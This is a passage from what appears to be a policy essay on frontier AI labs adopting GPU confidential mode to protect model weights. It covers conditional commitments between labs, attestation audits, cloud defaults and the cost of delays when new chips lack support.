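- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though it may not delay its models.

The second promise makes low-overhead measures more valuable. A lab that ran its research fleet in confidential mode and published the effect on throughput and latency could pressure Anthropic to do the same. But conditional promises achieve nothing if every lab waits for another to begin.

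Labs would also need a way to check that their rivals were keeping to an agreement. An outside auditor could use attestation to confirm that a server is in confidential mode without seeing the model. Attestation can't rule out an unprotected copy of the model on another server, so the auditor would also need a reliable inventory of the lab's GPUs and copies of the weights.

Cloud providers could make adoption easier by offering confidential mode as the default, with tested software. Yin and Wang want serving programs to detect the mode and change their scheduling automatically, which would spare operators some of the worst slowdowns. A default could also reach several competing labs at about the same time, but it would have less influence on a frontier lab that writes its own serving software and negotiates its server terms.

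Late support on new chips could make labs less willing to require confidential mode. In August 2025, NVIDIA did not yet support multi-GPU confidential mode on Blackwell. If support for the next chip arrived six months late, and those chips would have supplied 30% of a lab's output, a lab that refused to run its strongest model without confidential mode could fall about 94 days behind, compared with 21 days for a 7.5% slowdown.

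The lab could reduce that delay by using the new chips for less sensitive models and keeping its strongest model on older ones. A large customer could also order the chips only on the condition that confidential mode is available at launch, though it would have to ask for this while the manufacturer was still designing the chip.
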